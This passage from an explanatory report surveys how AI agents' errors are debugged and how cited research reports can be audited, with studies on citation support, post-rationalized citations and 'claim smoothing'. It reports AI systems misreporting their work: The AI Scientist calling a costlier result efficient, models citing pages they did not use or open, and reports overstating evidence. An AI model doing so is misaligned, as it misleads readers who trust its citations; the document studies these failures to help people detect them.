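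An error in a record may also be harmless. *VERSE* (2026) reports 3,868 replays of successful runs, each with a single fault inserted. Only 35.7% of the replays failed. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while cutting off part of the context did so 0.4% of the time. In a separate set of tests, inserting two faults together caused failure in 81.0% of runs, more than either fault did alone. An engineer who finds one error can't assume that it caused the failure, or that it was the only cause.

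For a fair comparison, an engineer should also rerun the agent without the edit, since it might succeed on a second attempt by chance. The saved state must be complete too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which tools failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 restored runs differed from the originals because the saved states omitted the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position made all 24 match. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem.

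### Debugging a single model

When a single model gives a wrong answer, a developer can rerun it to see whether the error repeats. Editing the prompt can reveal a cause, much as adding "This U.S. City" to the clue did for Watson's Toronto error. But a new prompt can affect everything the model does, including how it recalls facts and reasons about them. The model's written reasoning may also suggest where the error arose, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

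The developer can also replace part of the reasoning and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they corrected a single agent's step and resumed its work, so this kind of test doesn't require a pipeline. However, a model can ignore the edited text, as Claude usually did when Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted mistakes in its step-by-step reasoning. The steps also vary between runs. Because the fifth step might be a search in one run and a calculation in the next, the developer has no fixed step whose errors they can measure across many questions.

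Separate stages still let engineers replace one stage's output and measure the effect. Yoon and Kim replaced the router's output in 500 tasks, left the rest of the agent unchanged and estimated how much the router's errors mattered. An engineer can use the same method to find out whether a better search or a better reader is worth building, even if the first attempt at building one fails. The effect is easiest to isolate when later stages receive only the replaced output, but Bu and colleagues' models lost the most accuracy under that strict design. If later stages also receive the original question, they may compensate for a bad output, and the test then measures the harm that remains.

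## What a reader can audit in a cited report

Research agents now write long cited reports in minutes. A reader usually has only the finished report and its links, and can't replace one stage's output and rerun the system as an engineer can. To trust a sentence in the report, the reader needs to know which source passage is meant to support it and whether it does.

### What a log leaves out

Rasheed and colleagues describe the usual design of a research agent. A planning step splits the question into smaller tasks. The agent then runs searches, opens pages and sometimes executes code. A writing step turns the material into a report, and a reviewer agent may criticize the draft. A log of this work might list 40 searches and 25 opened pages, but a reader who doubts one sentence would have to guess which page it came from. Rerunning the agent wouldn't reliably identify the page, because the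 model may make different choices the second time.

The search step doesn't establish whether a source supports a claim. Many search programs rank documents by how closely their vectors match the query's, which reflects a document's topic rather than its conclusion. A trial showing that a drug relieves a symptom and a trial showing that it doesn't will both rank highly, because both mention the drug and the symptom.

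Rasheed and colleagues give an example from The AI Scientist, Sakana's system for running machine-learning experiments and writing them up. In one report, the system claimed to have made training more efficient, but the experiment had raised accuracy while using 23% more computation and taking 18% longer. The logs recorded which code had run but not why the agent called the result efficient, and outside evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

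Outside readers often can't even see a system's logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public versions of the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

### Four measures of auditability

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research. Its principle is that outsiders should be able to check a report's claims with far less effort than the research took, using only the report, its sources and a record that links the two. Since an agent can write a report in minutes, the comparison makes sense only with the time a person would need to do the research. The standard has four measures:

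provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report mentions / all conflicts between its sources

audit effort = time an expert needs to check a sample of claims / claims in the sample

Suppose an agent reads four pages and writes: "Saturn has 293 confirmed moons. Astronomers announced 128 of them in March 2025. Until then, the total had been 82. No other planet has as many." An expert checks all four claims:

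| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn has 293 confirmed moons | June 2026 list | Yes | 1 minute |
| Astronomers announced 128 in March 2025 | EarthSky article | Yes | 1 minute |
| The total had been 82 until then | Science News article | No, 82 was the count in 2019 | 4 minutes |
| No other planet has as many | None | No page to check | 6 minutes |

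Three of the four claims have a source, so coverage is 75% if a link counts as a complete path. However, the standard also requires the reasoning steps between claim and source. Two of the three citations support their claims, so soundness is 67%. The fourth page the agent read gives 285 as the current count, which conflicts with 293. The paragraph doesn't mention the conflict, so contradiction transparency is 0%. Audit effort is 12 minutes for four claims, or 3 minutes per claim.

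No single measure is enough. The true claim about other planets lowers coverage, and the false claim about 82 moons raises it. An agent could reach full coverage by attaching any link to every sentence, and only the soundness score would detect this. Scoring soundness and transparency requires someone to judge what a page supports and which pages conflict. At scale, a language model normally does this and makes the usual errors of a verifier.

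To make the measures easy to compute, Rasheed and colleagues want agents to build a graph as they work, linking sources to reasoning steps and claims with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts". Critics object that this is slow and expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that spending hours tracing claims afterwards costs more, and that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right. They give a constructed example but don't report a trial with readers, so the savings are still a prediction. An agent could also record a link to a source it never relied on.

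### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Several groups have measured something close to provenance soundness in real systems. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *SourceCheckup* in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It splits medical answers into statements and checks each one against the sources the model gave. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier version, which the developers used to test five models on 1,200 questions, checking more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models did poorly at producing relevant sources. The automatic checker agreed with a consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that working links didn't ensure fully supported answers, even for models that could search.

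Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. Their results, as of August 27, 2025, include these:

| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations whose source supports the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
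| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The most extreme figures deserve some doubt. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which 58%, or three or four per report, were accurate. Yet according to the middle column, almost none of its relevant statements had any support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. The judge was a language model whose ratings of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 tasks). About 15% of the links failed to load, so a statement supported only by a page behind a paywall presumably counted as unsupported. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%.

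A newer audit, from May 2026, separates what a reader notices at a glance from what takes work to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions and tested each citation in three ways: whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
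|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and skims will nearly always find a real page on the right subject, and may stop checking there. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited page supports the sentence, so a true sentence fails if the page doesn't contain the fact. A citation that followed several uncited sentences also had to support all of them.

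Citations supported their sentences less often when the models searched more. With at most two tool calls, about 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's supported their sentences. With up to 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the cited pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Another possible explanation is that agents attempt harder claims after reading more.

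### Was the cited page the one the model used?

A cited page can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the page to write it. In the test by Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ often cited documents only because the researchers had inserted words from its own earlier answer into them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

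In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues found 57% in their most similar test, but they used a different model and counted only the answers in which the inserted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim and required the altered passage to be cited for that same claim. When they left out the inserted words, the model almost never cited the passage, so the words caused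 the change.

Three search agents that other developers trained from the same model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. Their training rewarded correct answers and, for one agent, steps in its search, but it did not reward citing the right passage.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following its instructions rather than post-rationalizing when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the insertion the words were in the plot summary. They haven't checked by hand how often each explanation applies. Either way, a reader who opens the altered passage finds the expected words and has no reason to suspect that the answer came from elsewhere.

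### When the conclusion is stronger than the evidence

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every citation is sound. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. A smoothed claim rests on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but together they justify only a weaker or narrower claim.

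One report in the October 2026 study concluded that a method for training a shared model on data that stay at separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method reduces both the data problem and the privacy risk, but performance still fell as the data became more different, and privacy attacks remained possible. A checker that looked for one supporting source could easily have passed the claim.

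To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues built a pipeline of language models called SmoothScore:

1. One model extracts the report's main conclusions.
2. A "support" agent searches all the cited documents for evidence in favor of each conclusion, and a "skeptic" agent searches them for exceptions, limits and contrary results.
3. The system groups the evidence by aspect, such as cost or performance, so that findings on the same point appear side by side.
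4. A judge scores each conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for fundamentally misleading.

A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially overstated, and 4 or more that it is severely overstated. The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of research questions, choosing questions that required an agent to combine several documents. The ranges below run from each system's best set to its worst:

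| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its claims on every set. Agents were especially prone to dropping qualifications when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, since they had to pick one.

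Two people scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave exactly the same score as the first person for 56% of the claims and was within one point for 93%. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%. However, the first person gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the judge rated 3 or higher. If that rate held everywhere, the lowest share in the table would fall from about 23% to 14%, not counting any overstated claims the judge missed. The large differences between systems are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

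This is partly because agents often cite documents they haven't opened. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. They relied on search snippets for the rest, and Luna's snippets were typically about 585 characters long. A snippet may contain a study's main finding without the conditions attached to it.

The researchers then had both models rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both:

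| What the model received | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 29% | 61% |
| Search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the overstated claims. The models mostly kept the conclusions and added the missing limits. The rewritten reports were longer, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

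### Can people check, and do they?

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can check research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions in fields where they had published and chose the AI-written reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They had altered 120 of these to introduce an error and confirmed that the other 23 were supported.

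Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims.

The experts then reviewed the same claims three more times. In each round, they saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence wherever the verdict differed from the current answer, and decided whether to change that answer. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

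In the first of these rounds, auditing the agent's verdicts helped the experts a great deal, but not with errors they shared with the agent. The experts had been wrong on 40 claims that the agent got right, and they corrected 32 of them. They had been right on 23 claims that the agent got wrong, and it misled them on four. On the 16 claims that both had gotten wrong, the experts never found the right answer.

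Repetition explains only part of the improvement, because each round also used a stronger agent, ending with one built on GPT-5, and the experts knew the material better each time. Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Natural errors were common too, as 27% of the unaltered test claims were unsupported, although the sample favored important and risky claims.

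This kind of checking is slow. Building the full collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim over all four rounds.

Most readers have less time and knowledge than these experts. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that people with health questions may lack the database access, time or background to verify a source, and that they face this task only after they have a convenient answer. Singha Roy and colleagues, citing a large experiment by Li and Aral on trust in AI search, warn that users increasingly treat such reports as substitutes for reading the literature.

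In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors said that they looked up the references an AI system gave them and that doing so reassured them about the answer. Their accounts don't show how often they opened a link or noticed a mismatch. They also described judging whether a source was reliable and what methods it used, but an article in a respected journal may still not support the claim it is cited for. Vladika and colleagues cite a trial in which claims linked to guidelines increased doctors' trust, so wrong links could make some errors more persuasive.

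### Making checks cheaper

Imperfect links are still much better than none. Without them, a reader has to search for evidence from scratch, as for the last claim in the Saturn paragraph. With them, a reader can test a few claims in minutes and decide how far to trust the rest. If a share s of a report's citations is sound, the chance that n random checks find at least one bad citation is

1 − sⁿ

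For a report at the level of Claude Opus 4.5, where 77% of citations supported their sentences, checking five citations would find a bad one 73% of the time. If 98% were sound, it would do so only about 10% of the time. Spot checks therefore often expose careless reports but usually miss rare errors, so a reader who plans to act on a particular claim should check that claim. Spot checks also miss most smoothing, because the evidence against a conclusion may be in a document that the sentence doesn't cite.

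Developers could make citations quicker to check by linking to the exact passage and including a short quotation and a saved copy of the page. The reader would not have to search a long document or wonder whether it has changed. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the saved copy, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

When a conclusion rests on many sources, a short list of the evidence for and against it would help readers more than another link. Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the evidence that SmoothScore had collected and asked them to revise their reports. Luna's reports gained 4.4 points on expert-written criteria with this evidence and 4.1 with the full documents, which were about ten times as long. Whether people would benefit as much is untested, but a list that includes the skeptic's findings would at least let them see what the conclusion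 left out.

An automatic checker can also help a reader decide where to look first. The verifier built by Huang and colleagues, running on GPT-4.1, matched 83.4% of their final labels and cost about $1.16 per claim. A version that checked ten related claims together matched 76.3% and cost 21 cents per claim. Checking a report with 100 claims would therefore cost about $116 or $21, while an expert who needed 25 minutes per claim would take about 42 hours.
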